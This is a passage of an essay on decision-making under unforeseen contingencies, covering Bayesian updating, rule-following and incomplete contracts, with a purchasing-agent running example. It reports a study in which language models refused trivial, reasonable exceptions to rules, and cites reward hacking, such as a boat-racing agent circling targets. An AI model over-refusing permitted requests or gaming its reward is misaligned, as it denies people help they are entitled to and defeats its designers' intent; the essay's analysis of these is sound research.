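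Yet some discoveries ought to change the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson make this objection to reverse Bayesianism, and Piermont gives his own example. A card player thinks that he and his opponent both know the rules. The opponent's moves seem to make no sense under those rules, so the player concludes that the opponent is probably irrational. Then he discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing about the rules of either, but it now seems much more likely that the opponent is playing sensibly by other rules.

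Suppose that before the game, the player gave his opponent a 0.2 chance of being irrational. An irrational opponent would make such moves half the time, and a rational one, under the only rules he knew of, 2.5% of the time. After seeing the moves, he put the odds of irrationality at 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.025, or five to one. Once he knows of the variants, he thinks a rational opponent would make such moves 25% of the time, so the odds become 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.25, or one to two. He has seen no new moves. The old ones seemed strong evidence of irrationality only because he had overlooked another explanation for them.

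Defenders can reply that the player became aware of a possibility, which left the ratios unchanged, and also learned something, which changed them in the ordinary way. Piermont allows for this, noting that people have often taken in extra information by the time anyone asks for their new probabilities. But in the card game the only thing to learn is that the variants exist, and Piermont accepts that the mere existence of a concept can be evidence about things a person already had in mind. If so, becoming aware of a possibility can't always be separated from learning something.

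Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, replies differently to Steele and Stefánsson. He treats reverse Bayesianism as a result about decision trees in which every branch has a positive probability. In such a tree, anyone who assumes that the new branch won't be taken gets the old probabilities back. He takes their exceptions to show the limits of considering only belief changes that such trees can represent. This reply protects the result but gives up the claim that it covers every discovery. Reverse Bayesianism is a sensible default when the new possibility has no bearing on the evidence behind the old probabilities, but when the new possibility offers another explanation of that evidence, the decision-maker has to weigh the evidence again.

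### Evidence that was itself unforeseen

People often discover a possibility and learn something about it at the same moment. In Piermont's main example, a patient is waiting for test results. He gives disease A a probability of 1/2, and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. The patient can't apply Bayes' rule, because he never had a probability for "A, B or C1".

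Piermont's *extended Bayesianism* handles this in two steps. The patient first extends his old probabilities to the new distinctions without changing the old totals, for instance by giving C1 and C2 1/8 each. Then he applies Bayes' rule and removes C2. The remaining probabilities sum to 7/8, and dividing by that total raises A to 4/7, B to 2/7, and C1 to 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, as it should be, since the news was not evidence against either.

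The patient could have divided C's probability of 1/4 differently. If he had given almost all of it to C2, the probability of A would have risen to nearly 2/3, and if he had given C2 almost nothing, the probability of A would have stayed close to 1/2. Extended Bayesianism allows anything in between, but it still limits the patient.

Those limits can vanish. Suppose the manager's "on time" and "late" cover every order, whoever owns the supplier, and she then learns that a competitor has bought it. Here are two ways to extend her old probabilities, both of which keep "on time" at 0.8 in total and "late" at 0.2:

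| | First extension | Second extension |
|---|---|---|
| On time, no takeover | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| On time, takeover | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Late, no takeover | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Late, takeover | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Probability of late, given the takeover | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Extended Bayesianism permits either, and anything between or beyond them. Piermont proves that when the evidence doesn't fully contain any of the old events, the only requirement left is that anything with a probability of zero stays at zero. He calls such evidence a paradigm shift. The takeover qualifies, because some orders would have arrived on time without it and some would have arrived late. Binmore said that the manager would be foolish not to think again from scratch, and under Piermont's result she can, whatever nonzero probabilities she held before.

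In the card game, too, extended Bayesianism gives the player either too little freedom or too much. If discovering the variants doesn't count as evidence, the theory reduces to reverse Bayesianism and he can't change his mind about his opponent. If it does count, the evidence overlaps both "rational" and "irrational", and he may change his mind by any amount. Either way, he has to think about card games to work out how much weight to give the old moves.

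### A state called "something else"

An agent could try to prepare for unforeseen possibilities by adding one more state to its list, called "something else". Piermont mentions a version in which a state for what the person does not yet understand is divided with each discovery. A manager who had given this state a probability of 0.10 could move 0.06 to takeovers when she thought of them, leave 0.04 where it was, and keep her other probabilities unchanged. The species rules give a rough idea of how much probability to reserve. It is harder to decide what utility each act should have in a state that nobody can describe.

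Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, notes that analysts commonly assume it is the same for every act. Suppose the purchasing agent can place the order, with a utility of 10 if it arrives on time and 2 if it is late, or buy the part elsewhere, with a utility of 7 in either case. At 0.8 and 0.2 the order is worth 8.4. Now give "something else" the probability p, and give both acts the utility u there:

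Order: 8.4(1 − p) + up

Buy elsewhere: 7(1 − p) + up

The order is better by 1.4(1 − p) for any u and any p below 1, so including the extra state does not affect the agent's choice.

The assumption is often false, because an unforeseen event can reduce one act's utility more than another's. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that such an event would give the order a utility of −10 and buying elsewhere a utility of 5. If the event has probability p, the expected utility is 8.4 − 18.4p for the order and 7 − 2p for buying elsewhere, so buying elsewhere is better once p is above about 0.085. De Morgan's rule gave a probability of 0.02 for something new, and the same formula with θ = 5 gave 0.10. The agent would therefore place the order using the first estimate and buy elsewhere using the second, although both estimates come from the same 45 orders.

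Bordley's solution is to use the utilities of similar events that the decision-maker did foresee. The decision-maker lists the characteristics that matter, in order of importance, and looks for foreseen events that match the surprise on all of them. If there are none, they drop the least important characteristic and look again. An act's utility in the surprise event is then its average utility over the matching events. In effect, the surprise's probability goes to the events it resembles. If all surprises resembled late deliveries, the agent would raise the probability of "late" from 0.18 to 0.28. The order would then be worth 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 2 = 7.76, still more than 7.

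This is reasonable for a surprise with familiar effects, such as a flood at the supplier's factory. But when an event resembles no foreseen event, Bordley has nothing to borrow from. He goes back to giving every act the same utility, so the event again does not affect the choice. The competitor reading the client's production plans may well be such an event.

Another approach assigns an action a range of consequences instead of a single one. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, and who thinks only about whether it will rain. The investment pays 10 unless there is a revolution, in which case it loses 100. In one model, the investor tacitly assumes there won't be a revolution and values the investment at 10, which in some settings is the same as giving a revolution zero probability. The economist Paolo Ghirardato instead has the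 investor consider both −100 and 10 and give some weight to the worst case, much as Binmore does with lower and upper probabilities. If the probability of rain is 1/2, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average, and the investment is worth less than that if the worst case gets a weight of more than about 4%. But this approach still requires the investor to foresee a possible loss of 100, even if not the revolution that would cause it.

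Adding a "something else" state can favour acts that would do tolerably well in most circumstances, but it leads to a definite choice only if somebody supplies a utility for each act in that state, and those utilities largely determine the choice. It also doesn't add any acts, so an agent that hasn't listed "ask the purchasing office" won't ask, whatever numbers are assigned to "something else".

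### Paying to keep options open

The economist David Kreps asked how people's behaviour would show that they expected things they couldn't describe, rather than asking them to value those things. His answer was that they would give something up to keep their options open. Someone who knows that unforeseen things may happen won't want to commit today to everything they will do later, even if the plan has a different instruction for each event they can foresee.

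Suppose the client has to sign next year's contract now. The client can commit to supplier A or supplier B, or pay extra to choose later. It suspects that circumstances will turn out in one of two equally likely ways, but it can't describe either.

| Contract | First way | Second way | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B only | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Either, chosen later | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

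The open contract is worth 1.5 more than the better of the two commitments, so the client should pay up to that much for it. If the client could describe the circumstances, it could write "A in the first case, B in the second" into a contract today. That contract would also be worth 8.5, so the client would have no reason to pay to leave the choice open.

Kreps calls a set of options a menu, and his theorem runs from the choices to the table. If a person's preferences among menus satisfy certain axioms, there is a list of hidden states θ for which the value of a menu is

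V(menu) = Σ over θ of the highest U(option, θ) on the menu

The person's choices show which options they think might turn out best, so they never have to name the states. If adding a third supplier to the contract is worth nothing to them, they foresee no circumstances in which they would prefer that supplier to the other two.

The number of hidden states doesn't measure how many surprises a person expects, because lists of different lengths can fit the same preferences. Suppose a person cares only about having more options, and there are three to choose from. One list that fits has three states, in each of which a different option is worth 1 and the others nothing. Adding up the worth of the best available option in each state gives menus of one, two and three options values of 1, 2 and 3. Another list has three states in which the options are worth 2, 1 and 0, with each option taking each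 value once. The menus then have values of 3, 5 and 6. Both lists rank the menus in the same way, and so does a list that combines all six states. Dekel and colleagues describe later work, some of it their own, that determines a unique list by including lotteries among the options. Even then the probabilities remain arbitrary, because the worth of an option depends on the state, as it did with Savage's convertible.

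A preference for flexibility doesn't prove that someone expects the unforeseen, either. A client who could name both circumstances but couldn't prove to a court which one had occurred would also pay for the open contract. Dekel and colleagues admitted in 1998 that nobody had found a choice that reveals unawareness as clearly as bets on the urn with black and white balls reveal aversion to unknown odds.

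Kreps's idea is more useful as advice than the "something else" state because a person can follow it without describing the surprise. The purchasing agent, for example, could order one week's supply instead of a year's. But following the advice means giving something up, and the agent needs some estimate of how much the options might turn out to differ to judge whether 1.5 is too much to give up.

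### Hammond's growing decision trees

Most of these models assume that a complete list of states exists, even if only the analyst has it. Hammond objects that nobody has such a list. He wants a theory for decision-makers whose set of possibilities grows in ways no single model can describe beforehand. He claims that such a theory goes beyond risk, ambiguity and unawareness as others have modelled them.

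His main example is Odysseus, who has to sail past the island of the Sirens. A naive sailor's decision tree has two branches: pass close to the island and get home early, or take a detour and get home late. The sorceress Kirke (Circe) tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens' song stay on the island and die, which adds a further choice and a new consequence to the first branch. She then suggests that the crew block their ears with wax, and that Odysseus leave his own ears open and be tied to the mast, so that he can hear the song and survive. The first tree was accurate about the length of the voyage, but a sailor who calculated perfectly with it would have died. Kirke's advice helps Odysseus more by giving him better options than by helping him choose among his old ones.

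Hammond calls this growth *enlivenment*. A point where the tree used to end may become the start of further choices and events, or a new branch may split off partway along an existing one, as when the supplier changes hands between the order and the delivery. Since nobody can follow every branch to its end, the decision-maker cuts some of them off and assigns each cut a *subjective evaluation*, a single-number estimate of the value a full analysis of the missing part would have produced. They then choose the act with the highest expected value, discard the branches that this choice and later events have ruled out, enrich what remains, and repeat these steps before the next decision.

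Hammond's claim to have gone beyond a universal list of states is only partly right. He sets aside the naive sailors, because a theory can say nothing about growth that the decision-maker hasn't modelled at all. Fully modelled growth just gives a larger ordinary tree, so his theory covers the cases in between, where the decision-maker knows that the tree may grow but has modelled this incompletely. Even then, he considers only growth that stops after finitely many stages, with a final set of states and a final set of consequences. His argument for maximising expected utility applies to trees built from those final sets, which serve as the universal list. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, accepted that one could regard a completely specified tree of this kind as falling within a universal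 state space. In both versions he answers that the growth may itself keep growing, so that no single model ever describes it in full. That is plausible, but his formal results do not cover that case.

Hammond does offer a procedure that someone without the complete list can follow. It requires them to revise the tree before every decision, and it allows for new acts as well as new states. But the subjective evaluations raise the same difficulty as "something else". If the purchasing agent cuts its tree off at "a competitor buys the supplier", and writes −10 there for the order and 5 for buying elsewhere, it repeats the earlier calculation. Hammond agrees that full rationality would require a justification for these numbers, and that his theory doesn't provide one.

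He points out that chess programs have estimated such values by playing out a sample of random continuations from a position. The purchasing agent has no rules for generating a hostile owner's moves, so it has to get its estimates from experience with similar cases or from someone who knows the client's business.

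## The case for and against following a procedure

An agent that guesses at a hostile owner's moves may guess badly, and acting on a bad guess can do more harm than ignoring the takeover. The economist Ronald Heiner made a general argument for rules on this basis in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). Standard decision theory assumes that people are competent enough to solve the problems they face. Heiner argued that when their competence falls far short of a problem's difficulty, they do better with fewer options, and that this is why they keep to rules of thumb.

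### Heiner's condition

Suppose the purchasing agent can either follow the procedure or depart from it. Whether it should be free to depart depends on five quantities:

- π is the share of cases in which departing is the better choice.
- r is the chance that the agent departs when it should.
- w is the chance that the agent departs when it should not.
- g is what the client gains from a right departure, compared with following the procedure.
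- l is what the client loses from a wrong departure, on the same comparison.

An agent that always follows the procedure gains and loses nothing by this measure. An agent that is free to depart does so rightly in a fraction πr of all cases, gaining g each time, and wrongly in a fraction (1 − π)w, losing l each time. The freedom therefore pays if

πrg > (1 − π)wl

Dividing both sides by πwg gives Heiner's condition:

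r/w > (l/g) × (1 − π)/π

The left side is the agent's reliability. Araki (荒木, 1990) calls the right side the tolerance limit in *意思決定の信頼性* (*Reliability of Decision Making*), a study of Heiner's later papers. An agent whose reliability is below this limit does better without the option of departing from the procedure. Standard theory covers the special case in which r is 1 and w is 0. The ratio r/w is then infinite, so an extra option never does harm.

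Suppose an agent should depart from the procedure on 5% of orders, and a wrong departure does twice as much harm as a right one does good. For its departures to do more good than harm overall, the agent must be more than 38 times (2 × 0.95/0.05) as likely to depart when it should as when it shouldn't.

An agent can fail this test and still look competent. If 50 of 1,000 orders warrant a departure, and the agent spots 80% of them but wrongly departs in 5% of the other 950, it makes 40 right departures and about 47 wrong ones. The right ones gain 40g and the wrong ones lose 95g, so the client would have been better off with an agent that never departed. The ratio of 80% to 5% is only 16. If the agent cut its false alarms from 5% to 2%, the ratio would rise to 40 and the client would gain, but only by 2g over the 1,000 orders.

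The limit is high mainly because exceptions are rare, which gives the agent many more opportunities to depart wrongly than rightly. With l/g still at 2, it changes with π as follows:

| Share of cases that warrant a departure | r/w must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 5% | 38 |
| 1% | 198 |

An agent that never departs from the procedure still gets all 50 exceptional cases wrong. Heiner accepted that restricting an agent's options rules out acts that would help in some rare conditions, but he claimed that an agent below the limit would lose more than it gained by trying to pick out those conditions.

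Rules also make behaviour predictable, an advantage the five quantities leave out unless somebody adds it to l. Heiner pointed out that complex organisations depend on their simpler parts behaving predictably. If the purchasing agent always orders from the same supplier on the same day, the production planners can build a schedule around those orders. An agent that switches suppliers for a good reason may still upset that schedule.

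### When better information doesn't help

In Savage's example, a free opinion about the grapes can't hurt the shopper if she knows when to ignore it. But an agent that misreads information may do worse when it has more of it.

Araki sets out Heiner's treatment of this in two stages. First a warning arrives or fails to arrive, and then the agent responds to it well or badly. Let r₁ be the chance of a warning when a departure is warranted and w₁ the chance of one when it isn't. Let ρ be the agent's own ratio, meaning its chance of departing after a warning divided by its chance of departing without one. The reliability of the whole process is

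(r₁(ρ − 1) + 1) ÷ (w₁(ρ − 1) + 1)

Suppose a news service sends a warning in 90% of the cases that warrant a departure and in 1% of the others, a ratio of 90. The agent departs after 90% of warnings, but also in 3% of the cases without one, so ρ is 30. The combined reliability is 27.1 ÷ 1.29, or about 21. That is below the limit of 38, although the news service's own ratio is above it. A perfect news service would raise the combined figure only to 30, so the client would gain more by improving how the agent responds than by buying it better news.

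An agent that never misjudges anything is probably ignoring information it could use. More detailed reports are usually more accurate but harder to interpret. According to Araki, Heiner also found that, under certain conditions, combined reliability first rises and then falls as information becomes more complex, and that it peaks after the agent has begun to make mistakes.

### Whether anyone can know π

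An organisation can estimate the quantities in the formula for familiar kinds of exception. The purchasing office could review 1,000 past orders, count those where somebody should have departed from the procedure, and run the agent on the same orders to see when it departs.

Nobody can do this for a contingency that has never occurred. Under the species rules, the chance of something new is either 0.02 or 0.10, but that chance is not π, because many new events don't call for departing from the procedure.

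The limit also depends on which cases the office counts. Perhaps 5% of all orders warrant a departure, but the agent knows that a competitor has just bought the supplier. If half of all orders placed after such a takeover warranted a departure, the limit would fall from 38 to 2. The office would then have to measure r and w among those orders too, and it has no such orders. So the agent must decide what kind of case it faces before it can apply the formula, and this takes the sort of judgement that the procedure was meant to make unnecessary.

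The losses matter just as much. Suppose π is again 0.05, but following the procedure in an exceptional case would ruin the client, so a right departure gains fifty times what a wrong one loses. The limit is then 0.38. An agent that departed at random would pass with a ratio of 1, so the procedure itself is a bad one. If instead a wrong departure lost fifty times what a right one gained, the limit would be 950. In an unforeseen situation, the agent may not know which of these cases it is in.

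On Araki's account of Heiner's theory, decision-makers don't know when or how to satisfy the condition, but an organisation that satisfies it is more likely to survive, so workable routines emerge by trial and error. This is a good reason to trust an old procedure even if nobody remembers why it exists, but only in the circumstances that shaped it. A rule about approved suppliers, for example, may never have been tested in a takeover by a competitor.

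Langlois (2016), in *Rationality in economics*, gives an example of a rule applied outside its proper setting. An American driver keeps to the right without thinking, and is better off for it. When he pulls out of a car park in Melbourne, the same habit may put him on the wrong side of the road. Langlois distinguishes between not knowing the value of some quantity in a problem and not knowing how the problem is structured. Heiner's formula deals with an agent that makes mistakes within a known structure. It is less useful for the driver in Melbourne, because his habit was highly reliable until he changed countries.

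One argument for following the procedure doesn't require estimating π. Drechsler derives a preference for the status quo from two assumptions: its consequences are certain, and people dislike acts whose consequences they can't specify. The purchasing agent could reason this way on an ordinary day, when it knows what the approved supplier will do and less about the alternatives. After the takeover, the consequences of staying with that supplier are no longer certain, and a second supplier with a long record may be more predictable.

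### Simple rules and scarce data

The case for rules so far rests on the agent's limitations, but rules can also help an agent that calculates perfectly, because its data may be poor. Gigerenzer defends simple rules by appealing to *ecological rationality*, the idea that whether a rule is good depends on the environment in which somebody uses it. Brighton and Gigerenzer apply the contrast between small and large worlds to an animal that has to infer where food will be from where it found food before. The animal needs a rule that predicts the next patch well, which may not be the rule that best fits the past patches.

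The purchasing office's 45 orders, of which 9 arrived late, illustrate the difference. Suppose every order has the same 20% chance of being late. An analyst divides the orders by five weekdays and three carriers into 15 groups of three. There is about an 81% chance that at least one group contains two or more late orders. The analyst would then conclude that the carrier in that group is unreliable on, say, Thursdays, and would pay extra to avoid it. A colleague who used the overall rate of 20% for every order would make better predictions with less work.

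Statisticians call the analyst's mistake *overfitting*. The economists Al-Najjar and Pai model people who choose coarse rules to avoid it. Unlike the decision-maker in Heiner's argument, who can't use the detail properly, these people could use finer rules, but a small sample doesn't support them. How coarse the rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data, and a person may choose a coarser rule when more is at stake.

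Investment provides a well-known test. An investor can divide their money equally among the available assets, which requires no data. The main alternative, mean-variance optimisation, is a way to find the mixture with the best balance between average return and variability. It requires estimates of each asset's average return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together. That means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

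DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. They tested each model on returns from after the period used to fit it. They measured return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split, because errors in the models' estimates more than cancelled the gains from optimising.

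They also calculated how much data optimisation would need, using figures typical of the American stock market. According to Yuan and Zhou in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, it would need around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors commonly use about ten years of data. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes a popular version of the story, in which investors can switch to the complicated method in the year 2500 if the same shares and the stock market still exist, but says the research behind it is messier than this suggests.

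The original comparison has held up reasonably well. Gelmini (2024) repeated it and found that changing the length of the data period, or how long the investor holds the portfolio, is not enough to beat the equal split consistently. The 2009 result shows that a method which would be best with perfect estimates can lose its advantage with realistic ones. But Yuan and Zhou list later methods for dealing with errors in the estimates, so the result does not rule out every form of optimisation.

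### What the portfolio results leave out

The investor in these tests knows all the possible acts, since every portfolio is a division of money among listed assets. The consequences are all returns in a single unit. The investor lacks accurate values for known quantities, which is Langlois's first kind of ignorance. The purchasing agent doesn't know what a hostile owner might do, which is the second kind. The study gives no reason to think that a simple rule will cope with a kind of event its designer never considered.

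Companies faced surprises during the periods studied, but these affected the results only through share prices, so the tests had no equivalent of a competitor reading the client's production plans.

The equal split does give some protection against the unforeseen. With 25 holdings, the collapse of one company costs at most 4% of the portfolio, whatever caused it. This protection comes from spreading the money rather than from the rule's simplicity, since "put everything into one share" is just as simple. A procedure that tells the agent to buy a part from one approved supplier is more like that rule than like the equal split. If the client had divided its orders equally among four suppliers, a takeover of one would have exposed only a quarter of the orders.

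### How people and models treat exceptions

Following a procedure also has a drawback in everyday cases that its author did not provide for. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, measured how willing people and AI models were to make exceptions. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and a request that broke it, and made six versions of each. In most scenarios, the versions ranged from a serious violation to a trivial one. Each of 303 people in the United States saw one random version of every scenario, so about 50 people judged each version. The researchers gave the same 60 versions to 13 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Both the people and the models had to answer yes or no.

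| Rule | Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for a friend's flour | The cheapest flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Somebody has fainted on the pavement ahead | 83.3% |
| Give immediate food stamps only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family's income is $151 | 79.1% |
| Accept returned shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was torn when the customer received it | 72.7% |
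| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The models mostly refused, and the size of the violation had little effect on how often. In statistical tests, the OpenAI models as a group refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's models in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. The models were most flexible about the red light and the shirt, but even there they could be erratic. As the case for accepting the shirt grew stronger, the Anthropic models refused less often at first, then more often again.

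OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, refused to take back the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition. But the shirt was torn when it arrived, so from the customer's side it was still in its original condition. Many participants didn't need this argument, since they thought the customer was not to blame. Still, the argument suggests that some of these refusals come from a narrow reading of the rule, and that a more careful reader could have followed the rule and still accepted the shirt.

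The torn shirt and the flour are weaker evidence about novel situations than they may seem. The friend who set the $10 limit had probably not thought about a price of $10.01, so the case is unforeseen in the sense used here. But it is easy to understand, and the question states the one fact that matters, whereas the purchasing agent has to notice for itself that a change of ownership matters. Buying the flour therefore doesn't show that a model could manage the purchasing agent's harder task, although refusing it is a failure at the easier one.

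### What changed the models' answers

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of bringing the models' decisions closer to people's. They first told four of the models to follow a named ethical theory, which judged acts by their results, by duties, or by the character of the person acting. The models still mostly refused, and changed their reasons to fit the theory. When asked to consider results, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. When asked to consider duties, it gave the friend's instruction as its reason.

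Next they had a model write out its reasoning in steps, applying the rule and examining the exception before reaching a conclusion. To measure the effect, they averaged the gap between the model's refusal rate and people's across all versions. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the average gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training did much more. They trained GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, in some cases as a bare yes or no and in others with the participant's explanation. The average gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

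| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with explanations per scenario than from 303 without explanations. The paper's summary calls explanations critical because of this result, but Gemini did slightly better without them. The GPT-4o results also cover only some of the scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the rest.

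The last row matters most for unforeseen cases, because a model that had learned only about flour also moved closer to people on shirts, loans and late essays. To test whether the trained models had simply learned to say yes more often, the researchers checked whether they distinguished serious violations from trivial ones. They compared the models' refusals with people's under every possible ordering of the six levels of violation. The true order fitted best, so the models were responding at least partly to the size of the violation.

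Langlois argues that skilled people follow rules they can't fully state, and that they perform worse when they try to follow explicit ones. This may be why examples worked better than instructions to apply an ethical theory, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation. The refusals were not a fixed limit on what these models could do, because developers can make a model stricter or more flexible. Some developers have stated in writing how far they prefer rules or judgement.

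### Whether the exceptions were right

The study uses the participants' answers as its standard, so it measures agreement with people and not the quality of decisions. Where 59.6% of people would deliver the pizza, a model could match them perfectly by delivering to 59.6% of such customers at random, but it would then treat identical customers differently for no reason. When the researchers removed the randomness from their trained models' answers, the models generally gave the same answer every time to a given version. Consistent answers are fairer to customers, but a model that gives them can't reproduce the split in an evenly divided public.

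Heiner's condition gives a different way to judge the participants. Suppose that delivering at 10.01 miles is right and delivering at 25 miles is wrong. People made the exception 59.6% of the time in the first case and 9.4% in the second, a ratio of about 6.3. If a wrong delivery does twice as much harm as a right one does good, letting these people decide is worthwhile only if more than about 24% of the requests from outside the radius should be granted. If only 5% should be, the pizza chain would do better to refuse them all, as most of the models did. The calculation treats disagreement as error, which is unfair to people who just have different views about customer service. But it shows that a majority in favour of one exception doesn't settle whether staff should be free to make exceptions in general.

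The participants also didn't have to live with their choices by driving 25 miles or explaining an unauthorised payment to an auditor. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow rules more closely than the lay people they recruited, and that strictness may be better where an exception has legal consequences or affects many others. The food-stamp decision may be such a case. A family with an income of $151 is hardly better off than one with $150, but a counsellor who ignores the limit for one family needs a reason to enforce it for the next.

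These objections are weaker when the person who made the rule is also the person it protects. The friend wants a birthday cake and doesn't want to overpay. Paying one cent more for the flour gets her the cake, so it is hard to imagine her preferring the refusal. In cases like this, the models' behaviour was a defect by any reasonable standard.

This evidence may not describe the models now in use. All 13 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the results of further training show that such behaviour can change quickly. Newer models have near-perfect scores in DelegationBench, but those scores don't show what the models would do when following a rule defeats its purpose.

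The study's yes-or-no format also leaves out the option of consulting the friend. When GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, it added that the best course was to tell the friend about the price, but the study counted this simply as a refusal. If the friend could answer her phone, messaging her from the shop would be sensible at a price of $15 and slightly annoying at $10.01. Heiner's formula omits this option too, because it compares only following the rule with departing from it. An agent whose reliability is 16 when the limit is 38 shouldn't depart from the rule on its own authority, but it may still be right often enough for its doubts to be worth passing on.

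## Incomplete instructions and who should decide in the gaps

The client's instruction to buy from an approved supplier doesn't cover a takeover, and most contracts between people have similar gaps. Economists and legal scholars have long asked who should decide in those gaps. Here, the purchasing agent could settle the matter itself or leave it to the purchasing office.

### Why contracts are incomplete

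A complete contract would set out what each party has to do, and what it gets in return, in every possible state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Such gaps have several causes:

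- The parties fail to think of something.
- They could think of more, but the extra clauses would not be worth the time and the drafting.
- A clause would depend on facts that a court couldn't check, or that nobody can describe precisely.
- The parties expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or to let a court decide.
- One party keeps quiet to protect private information. A supplier that asked for a clause on takeovers might reveal that it was up for sale.

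More careful drafting would close only some of these gaps, and closing one can make another worse. If a school tied a teacher's pay to test results, the teacher would have a reason to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used this example to show that a fixed salary may be better.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. Designers often train a system with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do in each state. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models, whose rewards usually come from people's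 choices between pairs of answers. Those choices cover only the situations the raters saw. The resulting rewards can also favor the wrong thing, as when a model learns to write long answers because they score well.

### Residual control

In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore gave an answer based on ownership. The owner of an asset has the *residual control rights* over it, which are the rights to decide any use that no contract covers. Since somebody must have these rights, the parties should give them to whoever will use them best. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary, joint profit is highest when the rights go to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit more.

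Suppose the supplier makes the client's part with a special mould. The supplier could spend 6 on training its staff, which would add 10 to the joint value of the business. The client could spend 3 on adapting its production line, which would add 5 (the numbers are added for illustration). Neither can write these investments into the contract, so they will bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Each keeps what its own investment would earn without the other party, and they share the rest equally.

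With the mould, the supplier could earn 8 of its 10 by selling to other customers, so it would end up with 8 + 1 = 9. Without the mould, it could earn nothing alone and would get half of the 10, or 5. With the mould, the client could earn 3 of its 5 by finding another supplier, so it would end up with 3 + 1 = 4. Without the mould, it would get 2.5.

| Owner of the mould | Supplier gets (cost 6) | Client gets (cost 3) | Who invests | Net gain |
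|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 9 | 2.5 | Supplier | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Client | 5 | 4 | Client | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The supplier should own the mould because its investment matters more, and it will not invest if the client can take the mould away.

This argument is about motivating people who have interests of their own. An AI agent gets its goals from its designers and users, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict of interest returns whenever the agent's stated reward differs from what the human values. One solution in economics is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the results of every decision. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to give it all the client's objectives, including secrecy, reputation and good relations with suppliers. Nobody can write those down in full, which is how the gap arose. This favours leaving residual control with the client.

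Control is of little use without information, however. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to put one's choice into practice. A purchasing office that approves whatever the agent proposes has only formal authority. In their model, an agent that expects a well-informed principal to overrule it also has less reason to find things out, so a principal may do better by staying uninformed. It is unclear whether this will apply to AI systems, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the lessons for advanced systems speculative.

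### Maskin and Tirole's objection

In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the foundations of this theory. The parties in its models can't describe future contingencies, yet they choose their investments rationally, so they must have some idea of what those contingencies will be worth to them. Maskin and Tirole argued that the parties can therefore agree in advance on a method for reporting events after they happen, with penalties that make honest reporting the best choice for each party. If the method works, they lose nothing by being unable to describe the events beforehand.

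The client and the supplier, for instance, could do this without foreseeing a takeover. They would only need to expect that continuing to trade might be worth either 10 or −20 to the client, and to agree on how to establish which.

Hart and Moore replied that the penalties may not be credible. A penalty that makes both parties worse off gives them a reason to renegotiate as soon as it falls due. If they expect to renegotiate, the penalty no longer deters anyone from lying. This is a good reply where nothing prevents renegotiation, but Hart and Moore accept that the parties can foresee their payoffs. That is also doubtful in a large world, since the takeover brought a new consequence as well as a new state.

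Parties can still agree on how to handle surprises, even if they can't foresee what the surprises will be worth. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, consider a buyer who invites bids for a complex project. One bidder lists two items, a at 23 and b at 41, for a total of 64. The other lists b at 38 and c at 29, for a total of 67. The first bid is lower, but it leaves out c, which the project may need. A mediator therefore tells both bidders about all three items and asks them to price the ones they left out, without changing their earlier prices. The first bidder adds c at 16, for a total of 80. The rounds continue until nobody has anything to add.

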